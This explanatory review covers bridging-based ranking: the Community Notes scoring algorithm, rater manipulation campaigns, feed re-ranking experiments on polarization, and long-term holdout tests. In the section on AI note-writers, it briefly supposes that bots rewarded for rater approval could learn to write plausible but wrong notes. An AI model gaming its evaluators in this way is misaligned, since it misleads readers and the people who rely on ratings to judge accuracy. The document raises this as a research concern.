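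According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2020 internal Facebook study on ranking comments found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than content engaging only one side. The signs of quality included more helpful and respectful language and less engagement with bullying comments. Cunningham and colleagues give no effect sizes, so the study is evidence that diverse engagement is a useful signal of quality, but it doesn't show how well the signal works.

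Community Notes uses matrix factorization to infer from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. The method places everyone on a continuous scale, so it does not need party labels or separate groups.

Both methods have to wait until people have reacted to a post, whereas a classifier or language model can score a new post from its text alone. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of model in a field test on whole feeds. One ranking favoured posts that classifiers rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable. Scoring posts this way is fast, but it replaces people's approval with a prediction, which can be wrong about either side.

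### How the Community Notes algorithm works

Community Notes attaches corrections to misleading posts on X. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter launched the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and at first recommended notes with at least 84% helpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the system switched to bridging-based ranking on 28 February 2022.

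The algorithm converts the three answers into 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is higher for generous raters. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on one scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept $i_n$ is the approval that the other terms don't explain. An ordinary recommender would use $f_u f_n$ to show people what they already agree with. Community Notes estimates this term to remove its effect, and judges the note by $i_n$.

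Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen raters have a factor of +1 and four have a factor of −1, and the overall mean is 0.4. This example omits penalties and rater intercepts.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 16 at +1 | 16 | 12 |
| Helpful ratings from the 4 at −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Note intercept | 0.1 | 0.475 |

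For note A, the average rating is 1 on the larger side and 0 on the smaller side. The model fits both if $0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1$ and $0.4 + i_n - f_n = 0$, which gives an intercept $i_n$ of 0.1. For note B, the averages are 0.75 and 1, and the same calculation gives 0.475. Together, the four people on the smaller side count as much as the 16 on the larger side.

In practice, many notes get ratings from only one side. If ten people at +1 all approve of a note, their ratings imply that $i_n + f_n$ should be about 0.6, but not how to divide it. Training minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the intercept's penalty is weighted five times as heavily, the total penalty is smallest when the intercept is 0.1 and the factor is 0.5. With equal penalties, each would be 0.3. The model therefore attributes one-sided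 praise mainly to shared viewpoint until someone from the other side also approves. *Birdwatch* explains that Twitter's team would rather miss some good notes than show bad ones.

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear under a post, the same threshold as in 2022. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) lists this threshold as a current condition, along with a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and minimums for helpful ratings. In the simplified example, note B would pass the intercept threshold and note A would fail.

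The penalty also turns the threshold into a demand for more ratings. Laprevotte shows that with $k$ ratings and an average unexplained approval of $\bar r$, the intercept is

$$i_n = \bar r\,\frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

Every note in effect starts with nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 20 ratings, Note B's 0.475 shrinks to 0.33, so X would not yet show the note. It would need about 48 ratings in the same proportions to be shown.

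X runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts too rarely (less than 66% of the time in the 2022 version), then fits the model again. In 2022 this filter removed about half the raters. X now refits the model every hour, and a note's status can change for two weeks after it is written. Since November 2025, another model, the Gaussian scorer, has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

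### What published notes achieve

Twitter tested the algorithm by showing random groups of users misleading tweets with or without notes. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Twitter used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In an April 2022 survey that evaluated the chosen algorithm, the reduction was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

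Laprevotte cites several later studies of the notes. In one, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In others, notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

Delay removes much of this benefit. On average, a note appears 26 hours after the post, and earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by then. If a note halves the remaining resharing, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. This may explain why research on the program's gradual launch found only a limited overall reduction in engagement with misinformation.

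X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and an earlier analysis found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Disagreement only partly explains why notes go unpublished. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other condition in a reconstruction of X's main model. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like the ones they had, but among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established contributors after the first day. Going unpublished also discourages writers, who are far more likely to contribute again if X publishes their first note.

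Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Community Notes sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes, which avoids the bias of people who seek out a topic. These users rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published, so the rule would lower average quality somewhat.

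Platforms can also reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. Meta notifies some people who reposted or commented on the post, according to its explanatory page *Community Notes*. Musk announced similar messages for X in July 2026, as Campbell reports in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

### Other platforms and AI writers

Meta adopted X's published algorithm in 2025 and ended third-party fact-checking in the United States. Laprevotte, citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, reports that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. By September, Meta was nonetheless starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, though it will not publish notes there until it is confident the system works. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features.

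On Meta's apps, a note has no effect on how widely a post spreads. There is much less public evidence that platforms use bridging to rank ordinary posts than that they use it for notes. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up measured how diverse an item's audience was, and Facebook used one such measure, a "broad trust" score, as a sign of quality. Neither practice amounts to ranking a feed mainly by bridging.

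X made a larger change in July 2025, when it began allowing AI to write notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Among political notes, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. The gap does not reflect quality alone, because the AI accounts could write only about posts they classed as misleading, while people also wrote notes defending posts. AI notes did not receive a verdict significantly faster than notes by people.

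The share is now much larger. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write half of X's notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six that dominate. X's team replies that human raters still decide which notes appear. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on how much each AI account may write, based on how often its notes succeed.

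These limits protect raters' time, but they also reward bots for writing what raters approve of. A bot could learn to write plausible but wrong notes that raters on both sides rate as helpful, which would be proxy divergence. The study of COVID-19 notes can't rule this out because it was published in 2024, before bots began writing notes.

### Manipulating the score

Anyone with a large enough following can ask their followers to vote a note down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its over 160,000 subscribers to give an unhelpful rating to a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had gained helpful status about three hours after its writer proposed it and lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss, since other people were rating the note too. The magazine's researchers found at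 least 20 more such appeals by this channel and another.

Bridging makes a crude campaign by one side less effective, but it gives a lot of power to accounts on the side with fewer raters. In the example above, six more approvals from people at +1 would not help note A, but six from accounts with a history of rating like people at −1 would lift its intercept to 0.40, enough to reach the threshold. Blocking a note is even easier, since a single extra rejection from an account at −1 would cut note B's intercept from 0.475 to 0.375.

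Larger tests also show that suppressing notes is easier than getting them published. In Laprevotte's study of attacks on X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could get only 4.0% of their targets published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who deliberately give helpful notes low ratings. According to Laprevotte's summary, it found that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes.

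The simulations used the basic algorithm, without the defences X has added. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists methods for detecting groups that rate together, a model that predicts which notes will lose their status, and a waiting period that gathers more ratings before a note appears. The waiting period makes manipulation harder but delays notes further. Laprevotte's rule would reduce suppression by one account from 24.4% to 5.6% of targets but raise promotion by five accounts from 4.0% to 17.7%.

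As another remedy, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, suggest giving reliable raters more influence on the estimate of a note's quality. The current model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for their viewpoints. The change is meant to let the system reach a verdict from fewer ratings and better resist bad raters.

### Disagreement that does not fit on one line

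Community Notes describes each viewpoint with a single number, or factor. Twitter's team chose this in 2022 because adding a second factor only reduced the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073 on the small dataset it had then. The team expected to add factors as the number of contributors grew, but X's models still use one.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a two-factor version of the model to 212.9 million ratings. The first factor matched the political left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Including the second factor improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added little.

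Two Republican voters may disagree completely about a health agency. If both approve of a note about vaccines, their agreement bridges that divide, but a model with only a political axis doesn't count it as bridging. Andreou and Sirivianos also looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly split people by politics. X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral on it.

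These figures do not prove that X wrongly withheld the notes. If only people who trust institutions find a note helpful, it has not bridged that divide, and a stricter two-axis rule might also reject it. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the notes had low intercepts in both versions of the model, and they leave open whether X should publish them. The stronger case for a second axis is that it would help X distinguish notes that divide people from notes that few people like.

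The shortage of raters is a bigger problem for minor languages than the single axis. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Of the languages they compared, only Hindi stayed below the global rate.

### Whether bridging favours the bland

Critics worry that bridging would fill feeds with harmless material and bury arguments that need to be had, since a photo of a puppy can please both sides without helping them understand each other. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it or make everyone agree. However, a formula that rewards broad approval will not achieve this aim by itself.

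A platform can solve the puppy problem by comparing posts only with others of the same kind. In the field test by Stray and colleagues, one ranking replaced political posts only with other political posts predicted to be valued by both parties. Community Notes needs this less, because a note must add something to a particular post for people to find it helpful. Its incentives may even improve how notes are written. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which notes with a link to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being rated helpful, while links to strongly biased sources made a helpful rating less likely.

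Requiring cross-party approval can leave polarizing content uncorrected. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's scale with political data from 13 countries. The scale matched the left-right divide, and the system left polarizing content undermoderated around elections. A party's supporters are least likely to approve corrections to false claims they believe. Lowering the approval threshold would publish more of these corrections, but without the cross-party support that is meant to make people trust them. Bridging therefore works better alongside other sources of corrections than as a replacement for them.

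### Stability as the raters changed

The model in the 2022 paper was trained on ratings from 3,261 raters, and X's current model covers about 1.5 million. The formula, both penalties and the 0.40 threshold have stayed the same, but X has added more models, tightened its filters and lengthened its checks.

Raters' positions appear to be stable over time. Laprevotte estimated them from ratings made before 10 November 2025 and excluded raters who joined later. Rules based on these positions still recovered 75.4% of the notes that X published over about the next nine months. The 90.8% helpful share among randomly chosen raters in the same period also suggests that X's published notes have kept their broad appeal. There is no comparable figure for earlier years, so a slow decline could have gone unnoticed.

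The composition of the crowd still matters. A small minority casts most of the ratings (the Gini coefficient is 0.718), so a change in the habits of a few very active people could affect many notes. The axis could also move, because at each refit it is set by whichever disagreement best explains the ratings. In June 2026, the disagreement over institutions was nearly as strong as the one over politics (619 to 717 on the measure Andreou and Sirivianos used). If enough new raters cared more about institutions than about parties, the same formula could begin to bridge a different divide without anyone at X deciding that it should.

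## Field experiments that re-rank whole feeds to reduce hostility

Community Notes uses bridging to choose which notes to show. To test whether similar ideas can make people less hostile, researchers have to change the feeds people read. That usually requires the platform's help, which is rarely available, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Some researchers have instead used browser extensions that rearrange a feed before it appears.

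The largest such experiment is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues changed what 9,386 American users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to one of five rankers or to a control group.

When a participant opened a feed, the extension fetched roughly the first 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which returned a new selection or order. Advertisements stayed in place. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so slower loading could not explain a difference between the groups.

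### The five rankers

Three of the rankers came from a public contest with $60,000 in prize money. The research team added two that use text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped pay for testing them.

*Uprank Bridging*, one of the Jigsaw pair, reordered posts and comments without adding or removing any. It scored each text by averaging six classifiers, which detected reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Posts moved by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

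*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* subtracted penalties from the same average:

$$S = B - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here $B$ is the bridging average, $P$ measures divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ measures abuse such as insults and threats. Suppose a moving story about a friend's lost job ends with an attack on the other party. It scores 0.6 for $B$, 0.7 for $P$ and 0.3 for $T$. A polite question about a bus timetable scores 0.4 for $B$ and zero for $P$ and $T$. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the story first, by 0.6 to 0.4. The penalties for $P$ and $T$ lower the story's score to 0.1, so the question ranks first with its unchanged score of 0.4.

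The ranker closest to bridging-based ranking was *Diverse Approval*, described in the previous section, which replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties. A language model rated each possible replacement from 1 to 5 for an average Democrat and an average Republican, and a post needed at least a 3 for both. If less than 15% of a feed was political, the ranker added more posts that met this threshold.

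*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts. Many of the replacements contradicted a party's image, such as posts in which a prominent conservative supports a Democratic politician. In others, a source the reader usually agreed with expressed an opinion the reader did not share, or the reverse.

*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news organizations with high reliability ratings, which made up at most 15% of what a person saw each day. It drew half of these posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from the left and the right, then chose posts on topics similar to those already in the person's feed.

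### A small fall in polarization

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Their index combined ratings of each party's voters on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" with answers to questions about having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small change.

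On the thermometer alone, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40. This result is less certain than the one for the index, since the 95% range runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. Stray and colleagues compare the change to two and a half years of growth in American polarization, at about 0.6 points a year. The comparison is correct, but it mainly shows how slowly the average gap has grown, and few people would notice a gap of 38.5 points instead of 40.

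Participants also felt slightly cooler toward their own party, which accounted for about half of the reduction. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
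|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level. SD = standard deviations.

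Only *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* significantly reduced polarization on their own. The other Jigsaw ranker, which promoted bridging content without demoting toxic content, did not. This is weak evidence that demotion is what matters, because the difference between the two Jigsaw rankers could easily be due to chance and *Add News* demoted nothing.

*Diverse Approval* had the smallest estimated effect, which is disappointing for advocates of bridging. But the result does not rule out a benefit from real cross-party approval, because the researchers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions about what each party would value.

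The experiment was barely large enough for effects this small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that about 1,500 people per ranker would be enough to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations. Surveying the same people repeatedly made the final estimates more precise than that, but every measured effect on polarization was smaller than 0.05 standard deviations, so the table is a poor basis for choosing the best ranker.

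### Worse experiences and mixed effects on use

The surveys also asked whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. The score combining these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. *Add News* had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also the largest estimated decline in this score. The news it added did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

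The evidence that experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and testing that many raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction would lower the threshold for significance from 5% to 0.5%. Judging by the published margins of error, the experience result would meet that threshold but the polarization result would not. That correction may be stricter than necessary, since most of the rankers were designed to reduce polarization.

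Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankers, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These headline figures may describe only the two Jigsaw rankers, because the paper's supplement gives almost exactly the same numbers for those two alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates would instead be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

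Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook through the extension, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7%. *Diverse Approval* reduced time on X by about 17%. Stray and colleagues call the effects on engagement small, and the paper's title describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". In the tests covered in earlier sections, however, platforms treated changes of a few tenths of a percent as important. The losses and gains partly cancelled out across the three services, but that would not help Facebook's owner, which does not own X.

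The extension recorded only computer use, so some of the missing Facebook time may have moved to phones. The rise on X may mean that people liked the new feed more, or that they scrolled longer to find what they wanted.

### Who stayed, and for how long

The team screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The team had originally planned for up to 12,000 final responses.

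Follow-up survey response rates were about the same in every group, so dropouts probably did not create the main results. But the findings apply to people who accepted a research extension and kept it. Participants also had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, which excludes many ordinary users.

Most people had been reading a changed feed for less than the full six months when they answered. The contest's three rankers started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21. About 60% of all follow-up responses came from the first follow-up survey, which began on October 29. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a settled effect, because users usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months. But the main estimate combines early and late answers, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

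The rankers' effect on polarization outside X is also unclear. Among people who had not used X during the two weeks before treatment, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. When the researchers added people who had used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimate returned to 0.027.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

The method came from an earlier experiment on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower change, moving hostile political posts up or down. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile.

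In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, it either moved hostile posts far down a person's feed or inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds. Each treatment had its own control group.

In a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues reported that demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on the 100-point thermometer. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects could be close to zero, since the margins of error ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for demotion and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the extra posts. But the opposite treatments had opposite effects, which makes a causal explanation more convincing than either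 result would alone.

While reading feeds that ranked hostile posts lower, people reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on anger and sadness may have been brief. Nobody measured whether the warmer feelings toward the other party lasted beyond the following day.

Stray and colleagues describe their effect of 1.5 points as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, while the 2.1 degrees are a change in warmth toward the other party alone. If half of the 1.5 points came from cooler feelings toward people's own party, the comparable figure would be less than one degree. A smaller effect in Stray and colleagues' experiment would make sense, since Piccardi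 and colleagues chose people with plenty of political content in their feeds and removed nearly all the hostile posts from easy view.

The study found no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to show that demotion doesn't reduce it. People in the demotion group liked 4.15% of posts, about a sixth less than the 4.96% in its control group. More encouragingly for platforms, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

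Meta's 2020 election experiments, which tested broader changes such as newest-first feeds, found no effect on polarization. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi explains this by arguing that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. That fits the results on X, although the experiments also differed in platform, year and participants.

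### Would a platform-wide launch do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because it would also cover phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively.

If someone does half of their reading on a phone, the extension changes only the other half. Covering both would double the effect if the effect were proportional to exposure. The experiments did not test whether it is, and the first few hostile posts that a ranker removes may matter more than the rest.

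Creators would have a reason to adapt, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook's 2018 change. But they would adapt to the score, which may differ from what it is meant to measure. The team dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had kept it in its ranking, creators could have gained reach by padding their posts. An attack that opens with a personal story might likewise score better without being any less hostile.

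*Add News* would face another problem if a platform adopted it for everyone. In the experiment, about 1,400 people saw extra posts from 95 outlets, far too few people to affect the outlets' business. If those outlets filled up to 15% of everyone's feed, a place on the list of outlets would be very valuable, and publishers and politicians would fight over who belonged on it.

The argument also leaves out the platform's own models, which would keep learning while the change is in place. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to the method by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), warns of one feedback loop this could create. When an extension moves a type of post down, the participant engages with it less, and the platform may respond by recommending less of it. This would strengthen the treatment but make it harder to tell how much of the effect came from the extension.

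After a full launch, the loop could instead make the feed hostile again. Suppose a platform penalizes insults but still trains its models to predict comments. The classifier would miss sarcastic posts that anger people without insulting anyone. Those posts would keep drawing comments, and the models would learn to rank them higher.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides some evidence for this concern. It combines a mathematical model with controlled experiments on the feedback loop between rankings and people's choices. Rewarding engagement in a personalized ranking made audiences more polarized and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content. A penalty for hostility would therefore have to keep counteracting a ranker that may be learning to favour such content.

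The browser experiments could not show this struggle at full scale, because a few thousand participants were too few to change models trained on everyone's behaviour. Each participant's history could still affect their own feed. The five rankers did not learn from participants' responses either. The experiments show that changing a feed can slightly change attitudes, but they provide little evidence about controlling drift under continual training, because they were run from outside the platforms on top of production rankers.

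*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for combining experiments at the scale where social effects occur with models of how those effects arise. A platform could run such an experiment by changing the ranking for whole communities, including their creators, and continuing to train its recommender on the results. A browser extension cannot do this because it changes one reader's feed at a time.

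### Choosing the aim of a feed

Platforms can re-rank feeds for aims other than reducing hostility. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) compared several ways of selecting and ranking posts in a controlled study with 1,500 participants. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports in its summary that bridging-based ranking can promote consensus, while "intelligence-based" ranking can make individual and collective judgments more accurate. A platform may have to choose between consensus and accuracy, because people from opposing camps can agree on something false.

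Another approach lets users control the ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values from psychology, such as caring, achievement and novelty. Users set a weight for each value, and the system ranked posts by the weighted labels. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants compared this feed with X's usual ranking of the same posts, without knowing which was which.

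People could recognize the feed that matched their values, though less reliably when they had adjusted many values at once. The average rank correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. This shows that engagement ranking does not deliver the values people say they want. The experiments did not test whether people would still prefer their chosen feed after a month, or whether it would make them less hostile.

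The ethical objection to ranking for social outcomes is that platforms should not steer people's political feelings. Giving users control partly answers this objection. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had agreed to changes in their feeds and could leave, but most users of a platform would never have made that choice, and they might not notice the changes. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience. Changes that go unnoticed are useful in an experiment, because participants who guess its purpose can distort the results, but they are a reason for concern if a platform makes them without telling its users.

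Defenders of re-ranking can reply that existing feeds already influence people. The group that saw extra hostile posts became colder toward the other party, so a ranker that happens to promote such posts affects attitudes too, even if nobody intended it. This is a good answer to the claim that leaving the ranking alone is neutral, but it doesn't settle who should choose the alternative ranking.

Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, and they used established survey measures to judge success. But those measures still involve political judgments. Their index counts cooler feelings toward one's own party as an improvement, which a committed party member might reasonably dispute. Piccardi and colleagues' list of harmful attitudes includes opposition to bipartisanship, although refusing a compromise can be a matter of principle. They count a post as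 hostile only if it expresses at least four of the listed attitudes, so a principled refusal alone is less likely to qualify.

Whether a feed demotes posts or replaces them also matters. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News, citing concerns about censorship. People could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling. *Diverse Approval* and *Challenging Stereotypes* went further and replaced posts, including some from accounts the reader had chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest this may have removed content people found meaningful.

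Even if users had the controls, the platform would still be responsible for the default. The challenge's organizers wanted to find good defaults because they expected most people not to change the settings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to impose their own values on a population. Users who do change the settings may not choose less hostility. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted to see, attacks on the reader's political opponents remained about as common as before.

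## Long-running comparison groups and what they reveal

A platform can withhold a change from a random group of users for years to find out whether an early gain lasts, while researchers with a browser extension can change a few thousand feeds for a few months. Most launch decisions rest on much shorter tests than these multi-year comparisons. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. The participants agreed that platforms care most about results over quarters and years but cannot keep ordinary tests running that long.

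### Building a holdout group

Platforms often assign people to groups with a hash function, which turns a user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes. To hold out 1% of users, a platform can set aside everyone whose number ends in 37. Whenever a team launches a change, the software skips those people. New users get numbers too, so about 1% of them join the group.

A comparison group measures the effect of whatever the platform withholds from it. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes holdout groups that get none of the changes a platform tests, so that the company can measure the combined effect of those changes. The company can then find that a year of launches did harm together even though each passed its own test, but it can't tell which launch caused the harm. For that, it needs a group that goes without one particular feature. According to Sigerson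 and colleagues, at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or longer.

*SQR* (2018), a guide to launching changes in stages, warns that nobody learns anything from most long-term holdout groups. It recommends them mainly when people's responses are likely to change over time, for example because a feature takes a while to discover.

### Separating what users learn from the immediate effect

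The result of a long test can change because users have changed, but also because of a holiday or another team's launch. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, separate these causes by writing the average of a metric in period $t$ as

$$\text{control: } \alpha + \beta_t \qquad\qquad \text{treatment: } \alpha + \beta_t + \tau + \delta_s$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta_t$ covers whatever affects everyone in period $t$, $\tau$ is the immediate effect of the change, and $\delta_s$ is the extra effect of $s$ periods of exposure to it.

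A change that raises activity at first can lower it in the long run. Suppose, as an invented example, that removing a filter against misleading headlines raises activity by 0.5% at once. People then slowly lose trust in the feed, which eventually lowers activity by 1%, with half of that loss occurring in the first six months. The total effect is +0.44% after two weeks, +0.39% after a month, zero after six months and −0.44% after two years.

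*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways Google measured $\delta_s$ for search advertising. One is to end the test by giving both groups the same version, so that any remaining difference must come from what people experienced before. The drawback is that the result is available only after the test is over, often months later.

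The other method measures learning while the test is still running. Each day, Google showed the new version to a fresh random group of people who normally saw the old one. That day, the fresh group and the long-term group saw the same version, so they differed only in what they had seen before. In the example above, after six months the fresh group would be 0.5% more active than the control group and the long-term group would be no more active than the control group, so the estimate of learning would be −0.5%. Google found strong learning effects for smartphone ads and cut the number of those ads by about half over two years.

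At Microsoft, Sadeghi and colleagues avoided the extra groups by comparing how much each group had changed since the first period:

$$\hat\delta_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1)$$

$T$ and $C$ are the averages for the treatment and control groups. Since this estimate needs only two groups, each can be larger. Compared with giving the change to 14 groups one after another, the two-group estimate has a seventh of the variance if a person's behaviour in two periods has a correlation of 0.5. But it counts any variation in the effect over time as learning, including variation that occurs because, for example, people use a feature more at weekends.

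Continual training causes a deeper problem for all these methods because the recommender learns too. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Among people in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

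Luo and colleagues explain that the system had been showing some of these people too few celebrity videos. These users' responses to the sleep reminders revealed the demand, and the system kept recommending related videos. After the campaign, both groups had the same software again, but their feeds differed. Google's first method would have attributed the lasting difference between the groups to users' habits, although at least part of it probably came from what the recommender had learned about them.

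### When the early result was wrong

Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality filters. Switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues report both results but give no figure for the two-year difference. The one-month results alone would have given Facebook a reason to drop the filters for everyone.

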